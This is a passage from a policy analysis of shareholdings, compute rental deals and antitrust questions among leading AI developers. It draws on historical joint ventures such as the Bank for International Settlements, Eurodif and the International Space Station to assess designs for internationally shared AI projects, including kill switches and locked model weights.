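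Jing, who worked on the inquiry, argues that smaller cloud companies could not compete for this business because they lacked the money to invest in the developers. The commitments were less binding than they first looked, since OpenAI later signed a cloud deal with Amazon. Jing also notes that Nvidia could favour the developers it partly owns when chips are scarce, though there is no public evidence that it has. Because Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it would have more reason to neglect smaller developers than to favour one of these three over the others.

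In November 2024, after winning its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court to order Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025 because it feared unintended consequences, and asked instead that Google report future AI investments in advance.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the case for unwinding the stakes. In it, the company warns that its cloud partners may prioritize their own needs or those of competitors they have invested in, and may use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as head of the FTC, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

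However, a forced sale would fix only part of this. Google would have more reason to compete with Anthropic, but it would still supply Anthropic's compute and see how Anthropic used it. It would also no longer have $147 billion to lose if Anthropic failed. In any case, American law is more lenient towards passive stakes. The Clayton Act, which restricts mergers, exempts shares that a company buys solely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition.

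### Cooperation on safety

Competition law may also stop AI developers from agreeing on safety precautions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that they test one another's models, report accidents to one another, share compute for safety research and agree on when to pause. They could do all this without owning shares in one another. Felstead expects such work to make the developers interdependent, because each would come to rely on the others' precautions.

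*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) examines the hardest case, a joint pause, in detail. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat with particular suspicion. A promise in OpenAI's charter might raise the same problem. It says that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

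Felstead suggests that Congress allow short pauses in response to specific dangers, subject to outside review, or exempt the sharing of safety information from antitrust law, as it did for warnings about cyberattacks in 2015. Regulators could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

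Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In early December, the subscribers' central claim was still an allegation. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, since companies can reach the same view separately, but Google's shares in Anthropic could help the subscribers argue that Google had a motive to agree.

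A narrow safety agreement has an advantage over a shareholding because it can limit dangerous work while leaving companies free to compete on price. A shareholding gives its owner a reason to compete less in every way.

### Renting compute from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The two companies soon enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in their filings:

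| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over about three years | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice that either side must give | 90 days | 90 days |

SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres and to make different types of chip work together, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. By then xAI had moved its training elsewhere, so an attack on Colossus 1 would have interrupted Anthropic's work and SpaceX's rental income but not the training of Grok. The enlarged deal also covers part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, according to its filing (quoted in Willison,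 2026), so a missile strike there could set back both companies.

SpaceX would lose a lot of money if the deal ended. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX's AI revenue that quarter was $7.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), so Anthropic probably paid about two-thirds of it.

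But SpaceX told regulators in June that compute was so scarce that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. If Anthropic left and SpaceX found another tenant at the same price within three months, SpaceX would lose only about $9 billion. The same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to find another data centre. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could end the agreements before the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere is ready. SpaceX could therefore do more damage by ending the agreements than Anthropic could.

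Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has written publicly that the company could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. SpaceX will have little need for the condition once the first notice dates arrive, because it can then end the agreements without giving a reason. Musk also said that SpaceX had asked for a short deal because it might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

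Jing worries about less visible uses of this power. A compute supplier can see when a customer trains its models and how much capacity it uses, and it could raise prices or let the service deteriorate at a critical moment. SpaceX might instead compete less aggressively because it profits from Anthropic's growth. There is no public evidence of either.

AI companies have withheld products from competitors before. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

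Google is now a customer of SpaceX too. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. SpaceX would therefore lose income if either of these rivals failed, but it could also put pressure on both.

### Profits without control at Anthropic

Anthropic has separated cash-flow rights from control rights more thoroughly than most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

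| Class | Owner | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
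| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |

Investors in the public offering paid $93.5 billion for about 8.5 percent of the company. On general matters, the founders' single Class F share would outvote all Class A shareholders combined. Anthropic (2026) announced that business partners bought another $26 billion of nonvoting Class N shares at the same price. The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip and memory companies.

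These sales support one part of Bostrom's proposal, because they show that investors will pay enormous sums for a share of an AI company's profits even when it comes with almost no control. But these investors have little influence over how fast Anthropic develops AI. An investor with large stakes in several developers might want them all to slow down, but it could not make Anthropic do so.

That decision belongs to the directors and, on some matters, the founders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, and could accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on the filing, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

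### Whether the ties have changed anyone's conduct

No public evidence shows that these shareholdings or compute deals have made a developer more careful or prevented an attack. American companies have strong reasons not to sabotage one another even without such ties, because the people responsible could go to prison and the victim could sue. The lack of any known attack by one leading American developer on another is therefore only weak evidence that the shares deter sabotage.

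Musk became friendlier towards Anthropic around the time of the SpaceX deal. Willison recalls that he had previously called the company "Misanthropic", but in May Musk wrote that he had met its senior staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. The prospect of $1.25 billion a month may have helped change his mind, though Musk gave his new opinion as the reason he was willing to make the deal. His praise did not bind SpaceX, which kept its right to end the agreements.

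In one of the clearest examples of cooperation on safety, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models for dangerous behaviour in 2025, though neither had a disclosed stake in the other. Their common interest in finding faults, and perhaps in their reputations, was enough to make them cooperate. Their investors may have encouraged the exercise, but nobody has shown that they did. Stronger evidence that shareholdings restrain companies would be internal records showing that a company gave up a plan to harm a competitor, or delayed a risky model, because of what it stood to lose on its shares.

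## Three joint ventures that outlived or failed a political break

The Bank for International Settlements, the uranium company Eurodif and the International Space Station all kept operating after their owners or partners became enemies or came close to it. The bank and the station kept serving both sides, but Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran, one of its indirect owners. The ties among American AI companies have not yet had to survive a break between governments.

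### A bank that belonged to both sides

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) opened in Basel in 1930 to handle the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. Its founders were the central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and a group of American commercial banks. Reparations ended within two years. The BIS then worked mainly for central banks, trading gold for them and giving their governors a place to meet each month.

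The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) makes the bank's property and deposits immune from seizure, confiscation and limits on moving gold "in time of peace and in time of war". Switzerland could not withdraw this protection alone because its treaty with six other governments barred it from changing the charter without their agreement.

The BIS was based in neutral Switzerland, but other institutions stored its gold, and in September 1939 more than half of its assets were in Germany, according to its *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997). When war began, the BIS suspended board meetings. That December it promised not to carry out transactions for one belligerent in the currency or market of another. Thomas McKittrick, an American, became its president and ran it with a German among his senior managers.

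The BIS, whose shareholders included both Britain and Germany, normally paid a 6 percent dividend, or 7.5 million Swiss gold francs a year. It kept this up until 1942 by drawing on a reserve, then paid part of it until the reserve ran out in 1944. Dividends for Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the Baltic states stayed blocked. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, paid the Dutch central bank's dividend and deducted it from the interest it owed the BIS.

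Germany went on paying that interest throughout the war. In October 1942 the British finance minister, Kingsley Wood, acknowledged in Parliament that the interest was part of the assets from which Britain received its dividend, according to Hansard. One MP calculated that Germany controlled more than 70 percent of the shares held by central banks, directly or through countries it had occupied. Wood replied that the proportion did not matter, because shareholders neither elected the board nor set the bank's policy. He wanted Britain to stay because, if it left, the Axis powers might take over the bank and all its assets.

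### What the bank's survival cost

Immunity from seizure did not protect an owner under someone else's control. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, and days later the Czechoslovak central bank ordered the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of its gold in London to a German account. The BIS obeyed, and Germany had emptied the account by the end of the month, according to the BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997). It later emerged that the Czechoslovak bank had acted under duress.

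The Bank of England held the gold and allowed the transfer. City AM's *The wartime story of the Old Lady and the Nazi gold* puts its value at £5.6 million. In its official history, the Bank of England argued that the British and French governments would have broken treaties by stopping the transfer, so legal protection meant to keep governments from taking the gold helped Germany take it.

Germany made most of its interest payments in gold, some of which turned out to be looted. According to the BIS's own history, postwar investigators found that 3.7 tonnes of the gold it had received came from the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands. At the bank's official gold rate, that was worth about 12.9 million gold francs, or roughly 20 months of full dividends. The BIS returned the same amount of gold in 1948.

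According to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a harsher American assessment in December 1945 concluded that Axis interests had dominated the BIS. The assessment also concluded that the bank had paid dividends to occupied countries even though the Nazis were bound to confiscate them.

In July 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which planned the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, recommended closing the BIS as soon as possible. The American Treasury strongly supported this. Bernholz (2009), in *Are international organizations like the Bank for International Settlements unable to die?*, describes how European central bankers, especially at the Bank of England, persuaded their governments to delay until the hostility had faded. It also helped that the BIS earned its own income, so nobody could cut off its funding, and that dissolving it required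 a three-quarters majority of its general meeting.

### Eurodif and Iran's uranium

Eurodif began in 1973 as a European company for enriching uranium for reactor fuel. Iran joined through Sofidif, a company it shared with France. Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was 10 percent. This gave Iran the right to buy 10 percent of the output of Eurodif's plant, which at full capacity would have been enough for about ten reactors.

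Iran also agreed in 1975 to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

France had the enrichment technology, the plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, and a majority of the shares. It had pressed hard for a French site, although Italy offered better tax terms. Genton (1980), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, listed as one benefit that a plant at home removed the political risks of depending on one abroad. France's partners had to accept those risks.

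Iran broke the agreement first. Its revolutionary government had little interest in nuclear power and told Eurodif in June 1979 it would not honour its commitments. Eurodif estimated its losses over the next decade at more than 9 billion francs, roughly twice the value of the loan. In October 1979, Eurodif obtained a court order that blocked repayment of the loan while arbitrators considered its claim. The first delivery of enriched uranium to Iran had been due in January 1981.

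Iran fought the order for almost ten years. A state's assets are normally immune from such measures, and a Paris appeal court lifted the order in 1982. But the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, disagreed, and it rejected Iran's final appeal in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). It held that immunity did not apply because the loan had financed the same commercial activity that gave rise to Eurodif's claim.

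The two governments settled at the end of 1991. Iran recovered $1.6 billion in all, including interest. American prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so this was worth only about two-thirds of what Iran had lent. Iran now wanted nuclear fuel again and demanded its uranium, but France said the contract had expired in 1990.

Iran kept its shares but not the right to uranium that had made them worth buying. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no claim on the uranium and no access to the technology. Iran was still entitled to dividends, but by 2007 France was blocking them under United Nations sanctions. The plant stopped production in 2012, but Sofidif still appears in the *Annual Activity Report 2025* of Orano, the French company that took over the business.

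Iranian officials have cited the episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium, leaving out that Iran cancelled first. The joint venture was supposed to make national enrichment plants unnecessary, but it ended up giving Iran an argument for building one.

### Claims about attacks in France

Some writers have blamed the Eurodif dispute for attacks on French citizens in the 1980s. The best-known of these attacks is the murder of Georges Besse, a former head of Eurodif. Gunmen shot him in Paris on 17 November 1986, when he was running the carmaker Renault. Action Directe, a French far-left group, claimed responsibility, and a French court later convicted four of its leaders. Less than a week after the murder, Iran's news agency announced that France had repaid $330 million of the loan (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986)). The timing has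 encouraged speculation, but no court has found that Iran ordered the killing.

A pro-Iranian network led by Fouad Ali Saleh carried out bombings in Paris in 1985 and 1986. In 1992 a French court convicted him for the attacks. The group that claimed the bombings demanded the release of prisoners, and France was arming Iraq in its war with Iran. The loan may have been another motive, but nobody has proved it.

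The evidence linking the loan to the French hostages in Lebanon is better. *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that French officials repeatedly said they hoped Iran would use its influence to help free the hostages once the two countries had settled the financial dispute. This shows that France expected something in return for settling, but not that the kidnappers acted because of Eurodif.

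### A space station that needs both partners

The International Space Station has a Russian segment and an American-led one, which also includes European and Japanese laboratories. American solar panels supply much of the Russian segment's electricity. The Russian segment and the cargo ships that dock with it provide most of the propulsion, which the station needs because thin air gradually drags it down. American gyroscopes usually keep it pointing the right way, but Russian thrusters have to help when the gyroscopes reach their limit.

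Under a 1998 agreement among 15 governments, each partner keeps legal authority over its own modules and crew. The partners also waive most damage claims against one another, and any of them can leave with a year's notice.

When the West imposed sanctions over Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling on America or Europe if cooperation ended. In July, the American and Russian agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, so each segment would still have someone trained to run it if one country's spacecraft could not fly. Rogozin's successor said later that month that Russia would leave after 2024, but in April 2023 Russia confirmed it would stay until at least 2028.

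Both countries had practical reasons to continue. Russia had no other station to send cosmonauts to, and America could not yet replace Russian propulsion. If the station lost its engines, more than 400 tonnes of hardware would eventually fall to Earth out of control. American export controls allowed work on the station, so neither government had to choose between the station and the sanctions.

The partnership did not stop Russia's armed forces from endangering the International Space Station. In November 2021 they destroyed an old Russian satellite in a weapons test, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The station's crew, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. Russia's space agency had a great deal to lose from damage to the station, but the military carried out the test.

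America has since looked for ways to move the station without Russian engines. In June 2022 an American cargo ship, Cygnus, raised the station's orbit. NASA had begun developing this ability before the invasion, and Cygnus had launched on a rocket with Russian engines and a first stage built in Ukraine. SpaceX's Dragon also raised the station's orbit in November 2024. NASA had planned to use Russian cargo ships to bring the station down at the end of its life, but in June 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million to build a vehicle for the job.

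Russia had meanwhile reduced its chance of becoming independent. It had been building a power module that could have supplied its segment with electricity, but in 2021 it reassigned the module to a future Russian station.

### Four features of durability

The three ventures differed in their legal immunity, their location, whether one partner could run them alone, and how much they mattered to the conflict:

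| | BIS, 1939–45 | Eurodif, after 1979 | Space station, after 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal immunity | Treaty protection from seizure | French courts rejected Iran's claim of immunity for its loan | Each partner has authority over its own modules |
| Location | Neutral Switzerland, with assets in countries on both sides | France | Orbit |
| Could one partner run it alone? | Perhaps Germany, if Britain had left | France could, and did | Neither could without new equipment |
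| Importance to the conflict | Small | Small in 1979, greater once Iran wanted enriched uranium | Small |

Immunity protects property only if the country holding the property respects it, as Western governments showed when they froze Russia's reserves. Switzerland had much less reason to break its promise to the BIS, because it was not at war with any of the owners and its reputation as a safe place for money depended on neutrality. A similar immunity might have helped Iran recover its loan sooner, but it would not have let a French court make the plant deliver uranium.

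France could exclude Iran despite its stake because the plant was in France and could run without Iran. On the space station, either partner would have put its own crew and equipment at risk by cutting off the other. The BIS falls between these cases. Germany might have been able to take over the bank, but it would have lost a neutral institution that other countries were willing to deal with.

### Good design or low value

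The bank and the station may have survived only because they were not worth fighting over. Britain's deposit and paid-up shares in the BIS came to between £3 million and £4 million, when Britain was spending more than £10 million a day on the war. The BIS was also a minor customer for German gold, and the Swiss National Bank bought many times as much. The space station had scientific and political value, but neither Russia nor Ukraine could use it to win a battle.

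Low military value does not seem to have been enough to keep other joint space projects going. In 2022 the European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on ExoMars, a Mars rover mission with no bearing on the war. Russia stopped launching Soyuz rockets from the European site in French Guiana and recalled its staff. These projects had partners from the same countries as the station and faced the same crisis, but both sides could abandon them without immediate danger. Mutual dependence therefore seems to explain part of the station's survival.

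Russia also kept 36 communications satellites that were waiting for launch at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. They belonged to OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government, and were more relevant to the war than a Mars rover. Russia had demanded that Britain sell its shares and that OneWeb guarantee the satellites would have no military use.

A partnership can also end because one partner no longer wants what it produces, as happened with Eurodif. Iran left in 1979 because it did not want the uranium, even though it risked losing access to a $1 billion loan. When Iran wanted the uranium again, France had a further reason to refuse because nuclear fuel is sensitive.

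Bernholz gives 11 reasons why international organisations survive and finds all of them in the BIS, from its treaty to the pleasant meetings that governors were reluctant to give up. Because the BIS had every advantage on the list, we can't tell from its case alone which ones it needed. The best evidence that its design helped is that it outlasted the American Treasury's opposition after the war. But by then it was also useful, because several European countries needed an agent to settle payments among themselves.

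Good design probably helped the bank and the station, but it only had to withstand moderate pressure. Neither could have decided the conflict between its owners, as a leading AI project might. The closest case is Eurodif's uranium after 1991, when France, which controlled the plant, kept the fuel.

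## Designs for AI stakes and shared data centres that could outlast a crisis

A government in a crisis would have more to gain by seizing a leading AI project than by seizing a bank or a space station. Proposals for sharing such a project differ on who should own it and on what would stop the host country from keeping everything. To compare them, suppose that China blockades Taiwan and America retaliates against any Chinese property it can reach.

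### Promises and property law

Bostrom's company with open shares relies first on American pledges not to nationalise it, put special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also keep some of its data centres and copies of its models abroad, so that America would capture less by seizing what was at home. Foreign governments could hold keys to switches that shut down its American data centres.

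Suppose China owns 20 percent of the company, worth $200 billion, when the blockade begins. The American president can use emergency powers to freeze the shares and dividends within a day. China can sue, but the case would probably outlast the crisis. America can also order the company to cut off Chinese customers and withdraw its newest model from foreign servers. Governments that host the foreign data centres can seize the machines or cut the power. China can do this only if the company has built a data centre there, which American export controls make unlikely.

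The switches are China's strongest reply, but it cannot use them alone. Each of several countries would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the machines would stop if too few messages arrived. Bostrom did not want any single foreign country to be able to halt an American project, and suggested a threshold of two-thirds of the key holders as an example. Many key holders would probably be American allies that use the company's AI. China's $200 billion would therefore depend on whether American allies were willing to shut down American computers on its behalf.

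The first version of Bostrom's paper, from July 2025, suggested that treaties might make investors' rights more secure. An appendix he added in August argues that ordinary property law may protect those rights better. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, which leaves the other country with no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and Bostrom says this covers foreign shareholders, including states.

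One of his examples is Britain, which helped America build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war, but in 1946 the McMahon Act cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Another example shows the limits of compensation. The US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A state that lost its part in an AI project would likewise have little use for compensation that arrived after the race.

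The legal argument is weakest for foreign governments, the investors that matter most here because they would decide whether to commit sabotage. Bostrom acknowledges that America can freeze foreigners' assets in a national-security crisis. American courts have generally not treated such a freeze as a taking that requires compensation, and federal appeals courts have held that foreign states are not among the "persons" to whom the Constitution guarantees due process. A private Chinese investor might therefore have better protection than the Chinese government.

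### One model for two countries

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed that America and China share the technology itself by merging two of their best laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both countries would channel their government investment in AI into the joint laboratory, which would train one base model and make an American and a Chinese version of it. They would split the compute that runs the models roughly equally.

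The proposal relies on the fact that an AI model, unlike most weapons, is computer code, so the leader can give the laggard a copy and keep its own. Either country might secretly keep a better model for itself, so Goldstein and Salib want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world. As long as it is, a country that uses the laboratory's models can be confident of not falling behind.

They leave open where the laboratory would be. If it is in California when the blockade begins, America could lock out the Chinese researchers. China would still have a copy of the last finished model and the compute to run it, so it would be in a much better position than Iran was when France withheld its uranium. But America would keep the training machines and any half-trained model, and could pull ahead within months. The partners could reduce this advantage by dividing the training machines between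 the two countries and continually copying unfinished models to both, although training across an ocean would be slower.

This arrangement gives both countries a reason to protect the training, but not to protect each other's half of the compute that runs the models. If China attacked the data centres that ran the American version, the Chinese version would keep running, giving China an advantage. The partners could run part of each version in the other's country, but then the host could switch it off. An equal division would also require America to let China have far more advanced chips than it does now.

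### A consortium with locked models

Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. Its members held shares and votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, proposed it as a model for developing AGI in 2025, and MacAskill worked out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

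Nine countries would found the new consortium: America, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. America would own 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight would split 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train the largest models themselves would share 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. America could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

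The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the founders' consent, which could let America make even the major decisions alone. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the count left out their shares, America would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent.

The plan is meant to prevent America from taking over once the project has built AGI. Half the data centres would be in America and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. If America seized the data centres on its soil, it would have half the machines but would still need five other founders to agree to unlock the model.

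This protection works only if the hardware keeps the weights secret while the model is running. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so America might otherwise copy them from machines on its territory. Forethought's plan includes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

China would have much less protection. The consortium would encourage it to join, but not as a founder, so it would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. Ten percent of the equity would be set aside for well-behaved countries, half split equally and half by population, which would give China about 0.9 percent of the total if every country qualified. It could buy more, but the other members could still vote to cut it off from AI trade during the blockade, and it could not retaliate from inside the project. The plan therefore does more to protect America's allies from America than to prevent Chinese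 sabotage.

### Making a seizure worthless

Like any hostage, a shared data centre is safer if the holder has little use for it. Suppose China's half of a data centre in America is worth $20 billion, and America expects Chinese retaliation to cost it $8 billion. If America can use the machines as they are, it would gain a net $12 billion by seizing them. If the machines run only with codes sent from China, the seized property might be worth just $3 billion to America as buildings and power lines, and America would lose a net $5 billion by seizing it.

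The same reasoning applies to mutual hostages of equal value. Suppose American and Chinese investors each own $200 billion of the other country's AI companies. If both governments seize these stakes and give them to their own investors, neither country loses anything overall. The shareholders of the Nobel trust mostly kept the value of their property through a similar exchange. If the seized assets are worth only $50 billion to each country that takes them, each suffers a net loss of $150 billion, so both have a reason not to seize them.

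Matched stakes also require China to protect American investors. When a reader objected that Chinese property rights were too weak for this, Bostrom replied that this made an open Chinese company less likely but no less desirable.

Locks on the machines have limits too. The host can take its time trying to break them, and America, whose companies design the best chips, could install new chips instead. A locked data centre is still worth destroying, since a saboteur doesn't need to use the machines.

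### Switches that a saboteur could use

Kill switches protect investors from the host, but a hacker or a hostile government could use them to stop the project. An example with invented probabilities shows the trade-off. Nine foreign countries hold keys, and a hacker has a 20 percent chance of blocking any one country's messages. If the host breaks its promises, each country has a 70 percent chance of being willing to stop sending its own. The machines stop when messages from a certain number of countries are missing:

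| Missing countries needed to stop the machines | Chance that a hacker stops them | Chance that the key holders stop a host that breaks its promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 26% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 73% |

Forethought's plan doesn't specify how many founders must agree to use the kill switches. Bostrom's two-thirds rule would require six. If one is enough, a member could sabotage the project without hacking anything.

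These figures assume that the hacker has to attack each country separately. A hacker who blocked every message at the data centre would stop the machines without compromising any keys. Engineers could instead design the machines to stop only when ordered to, but then a host that had seized the data centre could keep it running by cutting the cable.

An authorised shutdown does the same damage as sabotage. A rival might exaggerate a minor breach to persuade the other key holders to stop a project that was getting ahead. The switches could instead slow the machines over several weeks, which would give the partners time to settle the dispute but would also give a dishonest host time to remove the switches.

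### Neutral custody and payment in compute

A custodian in a neutral country could hold foreign investors' shares, but the company's own government could still order it to stop paying dividends. Because the custodian can protect only what it already holds, America might deposit $50 billion of gold in the neutral country, for China to collect if America froze China's shares. A treaty could make the gold immune from seizure, like the immunity Switzerland gave the Bank for International Settlements. But even Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia within days of the 2022 invasion, so the two sides could not be sure that a neutral country would stay neutral.

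The custodian would also need a way to decide who broke the agreement first. If America froze the shares because it blamed China for a cyberattack, the custodian might have to hold the gold for years while investigators looked for proof. It could instead release the gold automatically after any freeze, but that would reward a saboteur whose guilt took time to prove.

Investors could take their returns in computing time instead of dividends. This would help if AI made countries so rich that extra money mattered little to them. An investor that wrecked the data centre would also lose its computing time at once. But the host could cut off access just as quickly, and unlike frozen dividends, months of lost computing time could not be handed back later.

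The investor could protect its share of the machines from seizure by keeping them at home, but then it would still have them after attacking the other side's machines. Good design can make wrongful seizure less likely, but a stake can deter an attack only if its owner could lose it.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war that America and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a first test of whether foreign ownership and regional trade protect a data centre. In early March, drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, Amazon confirmed (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). About a month later, an Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*,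 2026).

Amazon still could not repair much of the damage in September. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover data in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails, but this protection is limited when an attacker damages several sites in a region, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

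Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said their reason was Amazon's support for the American military, so American ownership helped make these buildings targets. The Guards later threatened that, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, they would destroy technology infrastructure belonging to companies in the region "that have American shareholders", according to eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*.

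Iran specifically threatened Stargate UAE, a planned data centre in Abu Dhabi. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) lists the project's partners as the Emirati company G42, Japan's SoftBank, and OpenAI and three other American companies. Mixed ownership did not deter Iran from threatening the project, and its Revolutionary Guards had already named G42 as a legitimate target.

The Emirates had long been one of Iran's largest trading partners, but that did not prevent the strikes either. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to lose than a state deciding whether to start a conflict. Iran also owned no part of Amazon's data centres, so the case does not show whether an attacker would spare its own property. A Chinese stake might have offered more protection, because China buys most of Iran's exported oil.

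Spreading data centres across several countries, as Bostrom suggests, makes it harder for one government to seize them all, but it can also put them within reach of other enemies. The Gulf still offers cheap energy and plentiful funding, as Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes, so companies may keep building there despite the danger.

### A lead too large for any promise

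If AI enabled the host government to disarm every other country, no court could make it keep its promises. Bostrom offers his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, when other countries would still have some power to enforce those promises.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr doubts that one country will suddenly gain such power. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, the host's partners would have time to respond while the host still needed their chips, data centres or customers.

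Even then they would find it hard to decide when to shut down the data centres. Acting early might destroy a project that would have kept its promises, but if they waited for proof, the host might already have replaced the switches. Mazarr similarly criticises the threat to sabotage AI projects, because neither side would know when the other's progress had become dangerous enough to justify an attack.

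### Rivals that build their own AI

Bostrom concedes that China might build its own AGI despite its shares, because it would worry that America might refuse to sell it the best systems. An American national project would give it even more reason to compete. Intelsat did not prevent competition either, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network called Intersputnik.

A separate Chinese project could make sabotage either more or less likely. China would have more to gain from delaying American AI if its own companies could win the customers, but it might fear American AI less if it had comparable systems for its defence.

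Members of Forethought's consortium would ban the largest training runs outside the project and cut off AI trade with countries that refused to stop theirs. A powerful country outside this monopoly would have a strong motive to attack it. The plan lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats that might persuade America to share AGI instead of building it alone.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

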